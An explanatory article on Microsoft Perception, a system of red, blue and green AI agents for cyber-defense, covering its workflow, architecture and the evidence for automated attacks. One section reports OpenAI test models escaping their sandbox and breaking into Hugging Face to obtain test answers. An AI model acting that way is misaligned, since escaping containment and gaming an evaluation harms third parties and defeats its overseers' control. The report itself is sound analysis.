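# Project Perception, Microsoft's system of AI agents for cyber-defense

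## What is Project Perception, and what job is it meant to do?

Microsoft Perception is a cybersecurity product in which a team of AI agents looks for ways into an organization's computer systems, checks signs of attack, and proposes or makes repairs. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses steps toward a goal and carries them out with software tools. Microsoft announced the product as Project Perception on 27 July 2026 and opened a preview on 3 August. At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft renamed it Microsoft Perception and put it on general sale (Microsoft, 2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* that five agents are generally available, while some features, including integrations, are still in preview.

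Customers use the agents inside Microsoft Defender, its product for detecting and responding to attacks. On the product page, Microsoft promises that a finding "moves straight to a fix, with fewer handoffs and less repeated analysis". Handoffs ordinarily take up much of a security team's time.

### From alert to repair

Most large organizations have a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches the organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. The team works from alerts, which are automatic warnings that a device, account or program has done something suspicious. Microsoft Defender groups alerts that seem related into an incident, which the team treats as one possible attack. Incidents go into a queue, and Microsoft's guide for security staff lists watching that queue as one of their daily tasks.

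For example, a monitoring tool at an online shoe shop might detect on a Friday evening that the web server has sent the customer database a run of odd requests, and raise an alert. An analyst in the SOC gets to the alert after working through those ahead of it. The analyst's first job is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real attacks and which to handle first. Many alerts have innocent causes, such as a software update or an employee logging in while on holiday abroad. To tell the difference, the analyst needs to check the web server's logs, the database's records, the history of the account that made the requests, and whether the same outside address has appeared elsewhere. This information is usually spread across separate tools.

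After an hour or two, the analyst concludes that the attack is real. Someone has been typing database commands into the shop's search box, and the shop's program has been passing them to the database as if they were its own. This is called SQL injection. The analyst blocks the attacker's address, which stops this attacker for the evening, but the flaw is still in the program and anyone can exploit it from another address. A flaw that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability.

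The analyst usually cannot fix the code, because it belongs to the developers, so the analyst sends them a ticket, a written request for work. On Monday, a developer who never saw the alert reads the ticket, works out again what happened, writes and tests a fix, and waits for the next scheduled release.

People did perhaps a day's work here, but the flaw stayed open for most of a week because the alert waited for an analyst, the ticket for a developer, and the finished correction for a release. In its November announcement, Microsoft attributes the first delay to "queue size or analyst capacity" and says defense too often proceeds one alert and one investigation at a time. Scott Woodgate, a general manager at Microsoft Security, described the later gap in CRN's *Microsoft's Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools*, saying that some firms that run security operations for customers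 have not yet turned what they learn there into fixes in the customers' systems. In the shoe shop example, this would mean blocking the address without fixing the search box.

SOCs could already respond to some attacks without an analyst before Perception existed. Defender had a feature called automatic attack disruption, which Microsoft describes as detecting and containing threats quickly, before they escalate. But in the shoe shop example, containing the attack is the quick part, and the diagnosis and repair still have to be done.

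Microsoft claims that one Perception workflow compresses roughly 146 hours of specialist time, according to *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum. That would be a large saving for an overworked team, but the figure doesn't include the time an alert spends waiting for someone to act on it. If agents finished an investigation in ten minutes and a manager then took four days to approve the repair, the customer would be exposed for those four days. Microsoft requires human approval for high-impact actions, so how much sooner repairs arrive depends partly on how quickly the customer approves them.

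Microsoft's stated aims for Project Perception include speed and easing the strain on security staff, since somebody has to watch the queue around the clock. Aleš Holeček, president and chief architect of Microsoft Security, told CRN that the target was to help staff "live a little more normal lives".

### The human teams behind the colors

Microsoft sorts the agents into red, blue and green teams, modeled on human security teams. A red team attacks its own organization, with permission, to find a way in before a real attacker does. A blue team defends the organization, as the analyst did when checking the shoe shop's logs on Friday evening. A green team repairs and strengthens systems, which was the developer's job in the example.

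Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play* that the colors are common terms in information security and not Microsoft's invention. Green seems to be the most loosely defined of the three. *Unified AI Defense*, a Microsoft community post that compares the company's AI security products, names the human counterparts as red teams, blue teams and "Security Engineering functions". Many organizations presumably have people who do the third job but don't call them a green team.

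In Project Perception, red agents simulate attacks, blue agents investigate and judge threats, and green agents repair or strengthen systems. A red agent might have found the search box flaw before anybody exploited it. A blue agent could have collected the logs and reached a verdict before the analyst opened the alert, and a green agent could have drafted a fix from the blue agent's evidence. This last step matters most for Microsoft's promise because it would spare the developer Monday's second investigation.

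The demonstrations at the launch resembled this example. They covered only web applications, according to *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*, by the research firm Forrester. Green agents built possible fixes and opened a pull request on GitHub, a service where developers store and review code. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer can accept or refuse. Forrester saw the coordination between agents as the distinctive part, since other vendors had already released their own red, blue and green agents.

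A web application suits such a system well because both the flaw and the repair are in the code. If a caller talks the help desk into resetting a password, there may be no code to fix. Montenegro raised this with Microsoft, which said the same agents could also pursue credential theft. That may well be true, but Microsoft did not demonstrate it.

### Security Copilot, MDASH and Perception

Microsoft has two other AI security systems that are easy to confuse with this one. Security Copilot is a chat assistant for security staff, about three years older than Perception. MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness, searches the source code of programs for vulnerabilities. The comparison in *Unified AI Defense* comes down to roughly this:

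| | Security Copilot | MDASH | Perception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What goes in | Questions, incidents, alerts, logs | Source code | Security signals, threat intelligence, information about the organization |
| What comes out | Summaries, reports, help with queries | Checked vulnerabilities and suggested fixes | Weak points, investigations, new detections, approved repairs |
| Main users | Analysts and IT administrators | Software and product security teams | SOC and incident response teams |

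Security Copilot could have sped up the analyst's work that Friday evening by summarizing the incident or writing the query that searches the logs. The analyst would still have had to open the alert, think of the question and take the answer to the developers. Microsoft describes Security Copilot as "AI that assists" and Perception as "AI that acts". United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* makes much the same distinction, between a chatbot that summarizes alerts and a coordinated system that can also carry out corrective actions.

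The two products overlap more than the slogan suggests. Security Copilot also has agents, which automate particular tasks, and Perception accepts requests typed into a chat. During the preview, Microsoft's product page described Project Perception as the system that "includes all security agents". The current page drops that claim and describes the two products as complementary and separately priced. *Unified AI Defense* supplies an answer for customers who ask whether Project Perception is just Security Copilot, saying that it is "not a Security Copilot rebrand". Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, a newsletter for people who work with these tools, observed that the overlap confuses people more than the differences do.

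Security Copilot and Perception are easier to tell apart by who moves work from one step to the next than by whether they have agents. With Security Copilot, a person mostly does this. With Perception, a customer can set a trigger so that agents start on an alert before anyone opens it. The agents then pass their findings to one another, while people review the results and approve important actions. This difference matters because many companies already have Security Copilot. Montenegro cites a January 2026 survey in which about half of the enterprises were buying or piloting it. Those customers have to decide whether having agents move work between steps is worth an additional charge.

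MDASH differs in what it examines. In Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), the post that announced it on 12 May, the company describes a pipeline of more than 100 specialized agents that takes in a body of source code and puts out proven flaws:

1. The system indexes the code and maps the places where an attacker could get in.
2. Auditor agents read through the code and propose suspected flaws, with their evidence.
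3. A second group of agents argues for and against each suspicion: can an attacker reach this code, and do harm there?
4. The system merges duplicates.
5. Where the type of flaw allows it, agents build an input that sets the flaw off, and run it.

MDASH might have found the flaw in the search box months before the Friday alert if it had been run on the shoe shop's code. Project Perception works from information that source code doesn't contain, such as who logged in that evening and which requests reached the database. It can also take in MDASH's findings, so that a flaw in an exposed shop counts for more than the same flaw in a program nobody can reach. Some launch coverage confused the two systems. Foley, for instance, describes MDASH as orchestrating the agents and models within Project Perception. The confusion is understandable because both have a harness, which is software that assigns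 work to agents and models and enforces limits on them. According to Forrester, the two differ in scope. MDASH finds vulnerabilities, while Project Perception is meant to cover everything from finding a path of attack to closing it.

### The launch in San Francisco

Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft Security, presented Project Perception at an event in San Francisco on 27 July 2026. She had returned to Microsoft from Google in February to replace Charlie Bell, and Foley calls this the first major security product developed under her. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, criticized her appointment, fearing that the company's goal was now "not to make secure products, so much as to sell security products". Project Perception is a security product for sale, but MDASH is some evidence against Uren's concern, because Microsoft's own engineers had used it to find 16 vulnerabilities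 in Windows, and the fixes reach everyone who installs the updates.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speeches. Gallot said that Microsoft sees about 100 trillion signals a day and that an agent working on the raw data would be slow and give "terrible results", so the company organizes the data for the agents first. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, spoke about MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the company's first AI model built for cybersecurity, and its lead over rival models on a benchmark. The benchmark result is MDASH's, and Gallot wrote in Microsoft's launch post, *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, that the model will be used first for software vulnerabilities and later for other security work. The score therefore doesn't measure how well Project Perception would have handled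 the shoe shop's alert.

Taesoo Kim, a professor at Georgia Tech, introduced a new research lab called FORGE. Kim had led Team Atlanta, which won a US Defense Department research agency's contest for systems that find and patch software flaws on their own, and Microsoft hired the team to run the lab. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* credits FORGE with developing MDASH. In May, before announcing the lab, Microsoft credited its Autonomous Code Security team with developing it. That team included several Team Atlanta members, so the two groups probably share many people.

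Microsoft also announced the External Red Team Alliance, which gives unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories for AI safety research and is assembling a network of outside specialists to test AI systems. *Microsoft's Project Perception makes a statement on Agentic AI defense*, from the Microsoft reseller WWT, also reports a demonstration of security features in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Targets AI-Era Threats with Project Perception and Stronger Agent Security* (2026) reports new protections against harmful behavior by customers' own AI agents. So the same announcement presented agents both as defenders and as a possible threat. Security Copilot did not come up at the event, according to Foley.

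David Weston, the corporate vice president for AI security, demonstrated several playbooks, which are reusable plans that coordinate agents toward one security result. On stage, he argued that "you need agents to fight agents". According to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), he also said that Microsoft still had to "earn the right" to make its agents more autonomous.

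## Are cyberattacks becoming automated, as Microsoft argues?

Weston's line about needing agents to fight agents is the short form of Microsoft's case for the product. Gallot gave a longer one in Microsoft's launch post, where she wrote that "the cost of offense is falling" and that approaches built for human attackers cannot keep pace with "machine-speed attacks". Kerissa Varma, Microsoft's chief security advisor for Africa, added a claim about who gets attacked, which Tredger (2026) reports in *Microsoft deploys agentic security system to combat AI-powered attacks*. Put together, the argument goes like this:

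1. AI makes attacking cheaper.
2. Attacks now run faster than people can respond.
3. Smaller organizations, once not worth the trouble, therefore become targets.
4. So defenders need AI agents too.

Decent evidence from 2026 supports the first two claims, although much of it comes from Microsoft. The third is plausible but mostly unmeasured. The fourth is a conclusion that doesn't follow from the other three without further argument.

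### The price of an attack

EvilTokens, a phishing kit that Microsoft took offline in September 2026, is a well-documented example of AI in ordinary crime. Phishing means tricking people into giving an attacker access, usually by email. According to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026), the kit cost $1,500 up front and $500 a month on the messaging service Telegram, or $7,500 for the first year.

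The kit abused a sign-in method meant for devices such as smart TVs and printers. Normally the device shows a short code, which its owner types into a browser on a phone or laptop. With EvilTokens, the criminal started the sign-in and sent the code to the victim, perhaps with a fake invoice. A victim who typed it in gave the criminal access to the mailbox without revealing a password.

This trick is older than the kit. Microsoft (2025) described a group using it in February 2025 with fake invitations to Teams meetings. The larger change came after the break-in, when the kit's AI tools read through the stolen mailbox, found the people who handled payments and suggested whom to impersonate. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes a version that rated each mailbox for financial exposure and produced three tailored fraud scenarios for it. Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's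 Digital Crimes Unit, described the same tools to reporters, and Microsoft said they cut work that took criminals days or weeks to minutes. Criminals no longer have to do this skilled work or pay someone else to do it, which is evidence that their costs are falling.

AI also helps attackers who build their own tools. In May 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that hackers had used AI to develop a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw, according to CIO Dive. The hackers meant to use it on a mass scale, but Google's researchers warned the software's developer in time.

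In spring 2026, Microsoft (2026) went further and wrote that the barrier to launching sophisticated attacks "has collapsed". Showing this would require comparing the cost of the same attack before and after AI. The rental price of EvilTokens isn't enough to make that comparison, because criminals were already renting phishing kits from one another.

### Fourteen days and 85 minutes

Microsoft's main example of faster attacks also involves EvilTokens. The company's November announcement opens with a campaign that used the kit "a year ago" and lasted roughly 14 days. More recently, Microsoft wrote, comparable activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

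The dates don't match. A year before the announcement was November 2025, but Masada says EvilTokens launched in February 2026. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026), a September post linked from the announcement, also suggests the kit was recent, saying it had "quickly become" one of the top services of its type. "A year ago" may be approximate, or the makers may have used the kit privately before selling it.

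Even if the dates are only a slip, the comparison is hard to interpret. The figures make the second campaign about 240 times as fast as the first, but Microsoft doesn't say what start and end points it used. The 14 days could include choosing the targets and going through their mailboxes afterwards, while the 85 minutes could run from the first email to the last. Microsoft also doesn't explain why it picked these two campaigns. Comparing an unusually slow campaign with an unusually fast one would produce a large ratio in any year.

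The attackers targeted 3,000 users, but we aren't told how many of them typed in the code. Sending 3,000 emails in 85 minutes has been easy for decades. Microsoft earlier described a campaign that it associates with the kit, and attributed the higher success rate to automation, including a way around the 15-minute expiry of sign-in codes. Some of that automation needs only ordinary software, not AI.

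The figures show that one campaign reached thousands of people in about the time the shoe shop's analyst needed to diagnose a single alert, which is a problem for any team that works through a queue. They don't show that attacks in general have sped up by a similar factor, or how much of the change came from AI.

Microsoft published better evidence of attackers' speed on 1 December. In *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, Maniath and Jasmin (2026) examined an intrusion at an internet provider, and Microsoft linked the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for testing defenses by attacking them. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), the attackers were querying subscriber records within seven minutes and, within 13, had planted web shells (small programs that let an outsider run commands)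 on three more servers.

An analyst with a queue can't be relied on to step in within seven minutes. An agent that took ten minutes to investigate would also have been too late to protect the subscriber records, though it might have saved some of the servers. However, a skilled intruder with ready-made scripts might have been nearly as quick, so the case is better evidence that attacks are fast than that AI is the reason.

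### AI-assisted and AI-run attacks

At the launch, Gallot said that the world had moved from AI-assisted attacks to AI-operated ones and now to "autonomous AI attacking customers". In an AI-assisted attack, a person chooses the target and directs the work, handing parts of it to AI. When AI runs the attack, it chooses and carries out the steps, and a person at most sets the goal. The difference matters for Microsoft's argument because an attack that needs a person at every step can only go as fast as that person.

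In most of these cases, AI assisted human attackers. EvilTokens translated, summarized and made recommendations, but its human customers decided whom to defraud. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft found that AI had assisted parts of the operation at the internet provider, but did not call it fully autonomous. Microsoft saw the same patterns in seven more intrusions, whose victims included a national rail operator and two universities.

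Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes a more automated case, in which attackers used ARTEX, a framework of attacking agents, to search GitHub for applications' secret keys. Agents then used the compromised applications to take further actions inside the victims' organizations. People presumably chose the aim, but agents seem to have done much of the work.

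Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report*, published in October, cites JadePuffer, which researchers identified in July, as an example of a fully autonomous campaign. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, summarizes the report as saying that attackers are starting to move to full autonomy. In July, Gallot had described this move as if it had already happened.

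### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The clearest AI-run attack of 2026 came from an OpenAI test in July rather than a crime. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release, and said they had inferred for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

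Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before it knew whose agent was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with its public models. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind the breach. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then said there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) called the breach "the first significant autonomous AI hack".

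This shows that an AI system can break into a real company without a person choosing the steps. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provide further evidence. According to OpenAI, they show that GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models are getting better at keeping up long, complicated attacks that take many steps.

The incident is much weaker evidence about crime. OpenAI had turned down the safeguards and used a model that was unavailable to outsiders. It also says the models used a substantial amount of computing power to reach the internet. A criminal would have to get past a public model's safeguards or use a model without them, and would have to pay for the computing power or steal it. Attackers do steal AI computing capacity, according to Microsoft's (2026) summary of the *Digital Defense Report*.

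### Smaller targets

Varma claims that attackers used to concentrate on larger economies and valuable targets, and that "AI is changing the economics of cyber crime". The logic is sound, because attackers can profit from victims with less to steal if each attack costs less.

EvilTokens partly fits this. Masada linked it to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes at over 10,000 organizations, or little more than one mailbox each on average, which looks more like broad targeting than a search for the most valuable victims. But these counts don't include the size of the organizations. The victims were also concentrated in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, India and France, the kind of larger economies that Varma says attackers focused on before.

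The *Digital Defense Report* also offers little support for the claim. According to Coker, 27% of attacks in 2026 hit government, 17% hit the IT sector and 14% hit research and academia. About a quarter of all attacks hit the United States. A small town hall and a defense ministry both count as government, so these figures could hide a shift toward smaller victims. Several years of data on victims by number of employees would test the claim directly.

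Some attackers choose targets with little regard for cost. A government that wants access to another country's power grid, for example, is unlikely to switch to small businesses just because they have become cheaper to attack. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said his agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026. The agency believes about 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary of Horne's lecture at the defense think tank.

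### Passwords, deception and unpatched systems

One objection is that many attackers don't need AI, because stolen passwords, deception and unpatched software still get them in. Microsoft partly agrees. In a passage on accounts and access rights, its *Digital Defense Report* says that "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI" and blames "too much standing access, too loosely enforced".

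Verizon's annual study of data breaches is a useful check, since Verizon doesn't sell Perception, though it does sell security services. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches started with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, which made this the most common way in, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. The figure a year earlier was 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen credentials were the first step in 13% of the breaches but appeared at some stage in 39%, according to Passwork, a password-management company.

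Verizon's researchers think that organizations' growing inability to keep up with patching explains more of the jump from 20% to 31% than AI does, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports, although newer models will probably make matters worse. The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so it provides little evidence about attacks in 2026.

Microsoft's more recent figures also show a rise in exploited public-facing applications, from 15% of incidents in 2025 to 24% in 2026. Phishing rose from 7% to 23% as the way in, while social engineering, the general term for deceiving people, fell from 15% to 7%. Social engineering evidently excludes phishing here, since its 2026 share is smaller. If the two categories don't overlap, deception as a whole rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller rise than in phishing alone. Coker considers AI a likely cause of the rises in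 phishing and exploited applications, but slow patching could explain some of the rise in exploited applications.

Microsoft answers the objection by saying that AI speeds up the old methods. Its *Digital Defense Report* says that "none of these represent new attack methods" and that the problem is their increased speed and scale. Some evidence supports this. EvilTokens sped up fraud, ARTEX sped up the search for stolen keys, and Verizon says that AI has in some cases cut the time attackers need to exploit a newly disclosed flaw from months to hours, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). A company that takes a month to install updates was fairly safe when attackers needed two months, but it isn't safe if they need a day.

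### Do defenders need agents?

If AI mostly speeds up old methods, many of the old remedies should still work. EvilTokens, for example, relies on device-code sign-in, which Cyber Security News advises organizations to switch off for everyone who doesn't need it. An office worker who never signs in on a television loses nothing, and the attack then fails whether it takes 14 days or 85 minutes. Ordinary two-factor authentication would not have been enough, because the victim completes that step on a real Microsoft page, as WeLiveSecurity, the security firm ESET's news site, explains.

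Microsoft lists phishing-resistant sign-in methods and strict limits on access among "the best safeguards against cyber attacks", and neither requires an AI agent. The action against EvilTokens did not require one either. Microsoft and a health-sector nonprofit went to court, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites, and British police arrested two alleged operators.

Prevention will miss some attacks, and those need a response within minutes. The response still doesn't have to come from an agent, since Defender could contain some attacks automatically before Perception existed. Agents are more useful when there is a lot of evidence and its meaning is unclear. After its break-in, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. Its team first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the analysis, so it ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can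 download, on its own machines. This is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but Hugging Face got that help from a free model, without buying a system like Perception.

The backlog of repairs may be a better argument for Perception than the speed of automated attacks. Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that repairs are getting slower while exploitation is getting faster. Agents that draft fixes could shorten the delay whether or not the attacker uses AI, provided that people approve the important repairs promptly.

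## How does the system turn security data into action?

Before an agent can draft a repair, it has to find out what is wrong and what the affected system is connected to. To apply the repair, it also needs a way to change that system. In its launch post, Microsoft divides this work among six layers, which it calls a "cyber stack":

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Supplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
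| Signals and sensors | Activity on devices, accounts and cloud services | Records and alerts | Defender, Entra ID, Sentinel and others |
| Security context | Those records, plus threat intelligence | A shared map of the organization | Perception, using data from the products above |
| Models | A task and the relevant facts | An analysis or a next step | Microsoft's own models and other companies' |
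| Harness | An alert, a request or a finding | Tasks for agents, and a record of their work | Perception |
| Agents | A task and access to the map | Findings, verdicts and proposed repairs | Perception |
| Actuators | A decision | A change in a real system | Microsoft's security products |

Microsoft explains what each layer is for but says much less about how it works inside. Its documentation for related products fills some of the gaps.

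### Signals and sensors

A signal is a record of something that happened, such as a login, or of how something is set up, such as a server without the latest update. Sensors in Microsoft's products collect these records. Microsoft names eight sources in a diagram in the launch post:

- Defender for Endpoint, which watches laptops, phones and servers
- Entra ID, which manages accounts and sign-ins
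- Sentinel, which gathers security records from many products, including other companies'
- Microsoft Defender, the wider product, which raises alerts
- Azure Resource Manager, which controls the servers and databases that a customer keeps in Azure, Microsoft's cloud
- User and Entity Behavior Analytics, which flags behavior that is unusual for an account or device
- Exposure Management, which looks for security gaps and potential attack paths, according to Microsoft's documentation
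- Threat Intelligence, which is information about known attackers and their methods

In March 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a total of more than 100 trillion signals a day, a figure that Gallot repeated at the launch. That averages about 60 million a day for each of the 1.6 million customers Microsoft counted in the same post, though large customers surely produce far more than small ones. A large total helps Microsoft recognize an attacker who moves from one customer to another. But it is a poor guide to how well the agents can see any one organization, because that depends on which of its devices and accounts have sensors.

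Many organizations also use security products from other companies. Since November, three of the agents have been able to work with signals from certain outside vendors, and Microsoft plans to add more. Different products often record the same kind of event in different formats, so Microsoft is previewing a feature that standardizes records as they arrive. A person or an agent can then write a single query that covers records from several products.

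### Joining the records into a graph

The security context turns separate lists of records into a graph, meaning a set of things and the connections between them. Suppose the shoe shop has a developer called Dana. Four facts about Dana's work might come from three different products:

1. Dana's laptop is missing a browser update (Defender for Endpoint).
2. Dana is signed in on that laptop (Entra ID).
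3. Dana's account still has a database administrator role from a project that ended last year (Azure Resource Manager).
4. That role can copy the customer database (Azure Resource Manager).

None of these facts would worry an analyst much. Plenty of laptops lack an update, and somebody has to administer the database. But together they form a chain:

**Dana's laptop → Dana's account → administrator role → customer database**

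Each arrow means an attacker who controls the thing on the left can use the thing on the right. Someone who breaks into the laptop through the outdated browser can act as Dana, use the role, and copy the customer records. A chain like this, from a place an attacker can reach to something worth stealing, is called an attack path.

The graph also helps with deciding what to fix. Updating the browser closes one way into the laptop, but a phishing email might open another. Removing the leftover role breaks the chain however the attacker got in. Sam in the warehouse may have the same outdated browser but no access to the database, so updating Sam's laptop can wait. A plain list of missing updates would rank the two laptops equally.

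Dana's graph maps what an attacker could do, and Defender also builds graphs of what an attacker has already done. In Microsoft's example, malware steals the cookies that keep a browser signed in. The attacker reuses them from a foreign address, then creates a rule that forwards the victim's mail. The device's records contain traces of the theft, Entra ID's logs contain the foreign login, and the mail system contains the forwarding rule. Defender links all three into one incident.

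Perception's context seems to combine several maps of both kinds. Microsoft's diagram includes an attack graph, an identity graph, an exposure graph and process trees, which show which program started which. The underlying technology may be Sentinel graph, which became generally available in 2025, according to Forrester's *Microsoft Ignite 2025*. In the launch post, Microsoft doesn't confirm that Perception uses Sentinel graph or explain how the maps fit together. It calls the agents' view "near real-time" but doesn't specify how often it updates each map.

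### Why querying the graph costs less

Companies that supply AI models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. They charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, so long logs are expensive to analyze.

Suppose the shoe shop's sign-in log has 10,000 entries for the week, at 300 tokens each. An agent would use three million tokens to read them all, and a second agent that needed the same facts would use three million more. A description of the path from Dana's laptop to the database might take 200 tokens. These numbers are invented. Microsoft calls the context "token-efficient" in its launch post but gives no figures.

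The real saving is probably smaller, because a well-designed agent would search the log instead of reading it all. But the agent would still need several searches to find Dana's path. It would look up who uses the laptop, then which roles those people have, then what each role can reach, and the model would have to read each result before writing the next search.

The number of searches also multiplies with each step. If everything in the shop has ten connections, three steps from the laptop lead to as many as 1,000 places. Ordinary graph software can follow all those connections quickly without an AI model and give the agent only the relevant path.

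With a shared graph, Microsoft's software joins the records ahead of time and keeps the result up to date, so each agent doesn't have to repeat the work. This is worthwhile if agents look up the same devices and accounts throughout the day, as they would when working through a queue of alerts.

Because the agents share a map, any gap in it affects them all. Montenegro warns that real intrusions tend to start in the blind spots, such as unmanaged accounts, out-of-date inventories and technology that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. If Dana reached the database with a separate password that no Microsoft product had recorded, the graph would lack that connection and the agents might find no path. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily help, because it would use the same incomplete map. Montenegro expects the system's performance to depend more on coverage than on the quality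 of the models.

### Choosing a model for each task

Agents use AI models to interpret what they find in the context. Microsoft says the right model for a task depends on quality, reliability, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and cost. Microsoft doesn't define reliability, but it presumably means how consistently a model gives good answers.

The best balance depends on the task. An organization may receive thousands of suspicious emails a day, so a fast, cheap model is attractive for sorting them. Reconstructing a break-in across five systems is rarer and harder, so a slower, more expensive model may be worth the extra time and money.

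However, a model with a higher price can cost less overall if it makes fewer mistakes. For example, a small model might cost 1 cent per alert and be right 90% of the time, while a large one costs 10 cents and is right 99% of the time. If each mistake wastes $10 of an analyst's time, the total cost per alert is about $1.01 for the small model and 20 cents for the large one.

The result changes if software can detect the mistakes, because the small model can then try every task first and hand off the 10% it fails, at an average cost of 2 cents per task. Searching code for vulnerabilities suits this approach because the system can often test a suspected flaw by running the program. Wrongly dismissed alerts are much harder to detect automatically.

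The best-documented division of work between models is in MDASH, the system that looks for flaws in source code. According to Montenegro, Microsoft's small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, is built to handle about 90% of the vulnerability work and send the hardest 10% to a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available. Techzine's *Microsoft announces Perception for more security context* identifies the frontier model as GPT-5.4. The same split may not work as well for triage, for the reason above.

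Microsoft doesn't say in its launch post or on its product page which model each Perception agent uses, or how it weighs the four criteria against one another. It is also unclear when models are chosen. Microsoft writes that the system "continuously selects" suitable capabilities, which sounds like software choosing a model for each request. Forrester seems to read it this way, comparing the system to a multiplexer, a device that switches between several inputs. But Microsoft also writes that its researchers test models and match each task with the best one, which sounds more like a list that people revise from time to time. This matters to customers because a new model could change an agent's verdicts even if nothing in their own systems had changed.

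### How the harness coordinates the work

Montenegro describes two main parts of the harness. An orchestrator agent decides where work should go, and a message bus (a shared channel for messages between programs) carries context between agents.

Microsoft's launch diagram shows red, blue and green agents in that order, but the order was less strict in its demonstrations. According to Forrester, blue agents took in threat intelligence that could go to red agents, which looked for attack paths and scanned for vulnerabilities. Blue agents could then rank the possible attacks and write new detections (rules for raising alerts). Green agents drafted the fixes.

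In Dana's case, a red agent might share the path through the laptop, and a green agent could then propose removing the role without finding the path again. This saves time, but it gives the green agent less chance to notice a mistake in the original finding. Forrester warns that failures can cascade in systems of this kind. In its launch post and on its product page, Microsoft doesn't explain what a message between agents contains or what the orchestrator does when two agents disagree.

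**Playbooks.** A security team can start work by choosing a playbook or by describing in a chat what it wants. In older security software, a playbook is usually a fixed series of steps, such as blocking an address whenever a certain alert appears. A Perception playbook has a set goal, but the agents choose at least some of the steps. This makes it more flexible, but also harder to test, because two runs on the same alert could go differently.

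Agents can start before an analyst does because triggers run the triage and investigation playbooks. Several playbooks can run in parallel, so one slow investigation doesn't have to hold up the others. But because Microsoft charges by use, a trigger that reacts to every minor alert could become expensive.

A **session** is the record of a piece of work. According to United Nations University, Microsoft's documentation says sessions capture what the agents did and recommended, and where people approved or intervened. Someone following a session can read an agent's reasoning, suggest an alternative or stop the work. If the agents wrongly dismissed the database alert, the session would be the natural place to look for the reason.

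**Access through MCP.** Staff normally use Perception inside Defender, but Forrester reports that it also has a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which lets them carry out the agents' actions from a command line. MCP is a standard way for AI models and agents to connect to outside tools, so a developer could presumably ask a coding assistant to start a Perception task without opening Defender.

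Microsoft has published more about a separate MCP server for Sentinel. According to Microsoft's documentation, an AI model connected to that server can fetch incidents, alerts and evidence, and search security records in response to a request in ordinary language. Security teams can also save their own queries as tools. Perception's server may offer something similar, but the Sentinel documentation doesn't establish which actions Perception's server allows.

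### From a decision to a change

The agents turn security data into findings, verdicts and proposed repairs. None of these changes a real system until it reaches an actuator, the connection through which decisions take effect.

Microsoft said little at first about how actuators would work. According to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), officials said only that actuators would help agents connect to actions while defenders remained in control. During the preview, Microsoft described them on its product page only as a way "to help agents act on a decision". On the current page, Microsoft adds two examples, "containing a threat or hardening defenses".

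More concrete examples are scattered across other announcements, and some of them belong to Defender:

| Change | Who or what starts it | How far it goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate a device | Perception's Attack Investigation Agent | The agent recommends it |
| Contain an account | Perception's Attack Investigation Agent | The agent recommends it |
| Fix a flaw in code | Perception's green agents | An agent proposes the change on GitHub |
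| Disable a hijacked GitHub account and end its sessions | Defender | Defender can do it automatically |
| Shield a vulnerable system until a patch is in place | Defender | Defender does it automatically during an attack (preview) |

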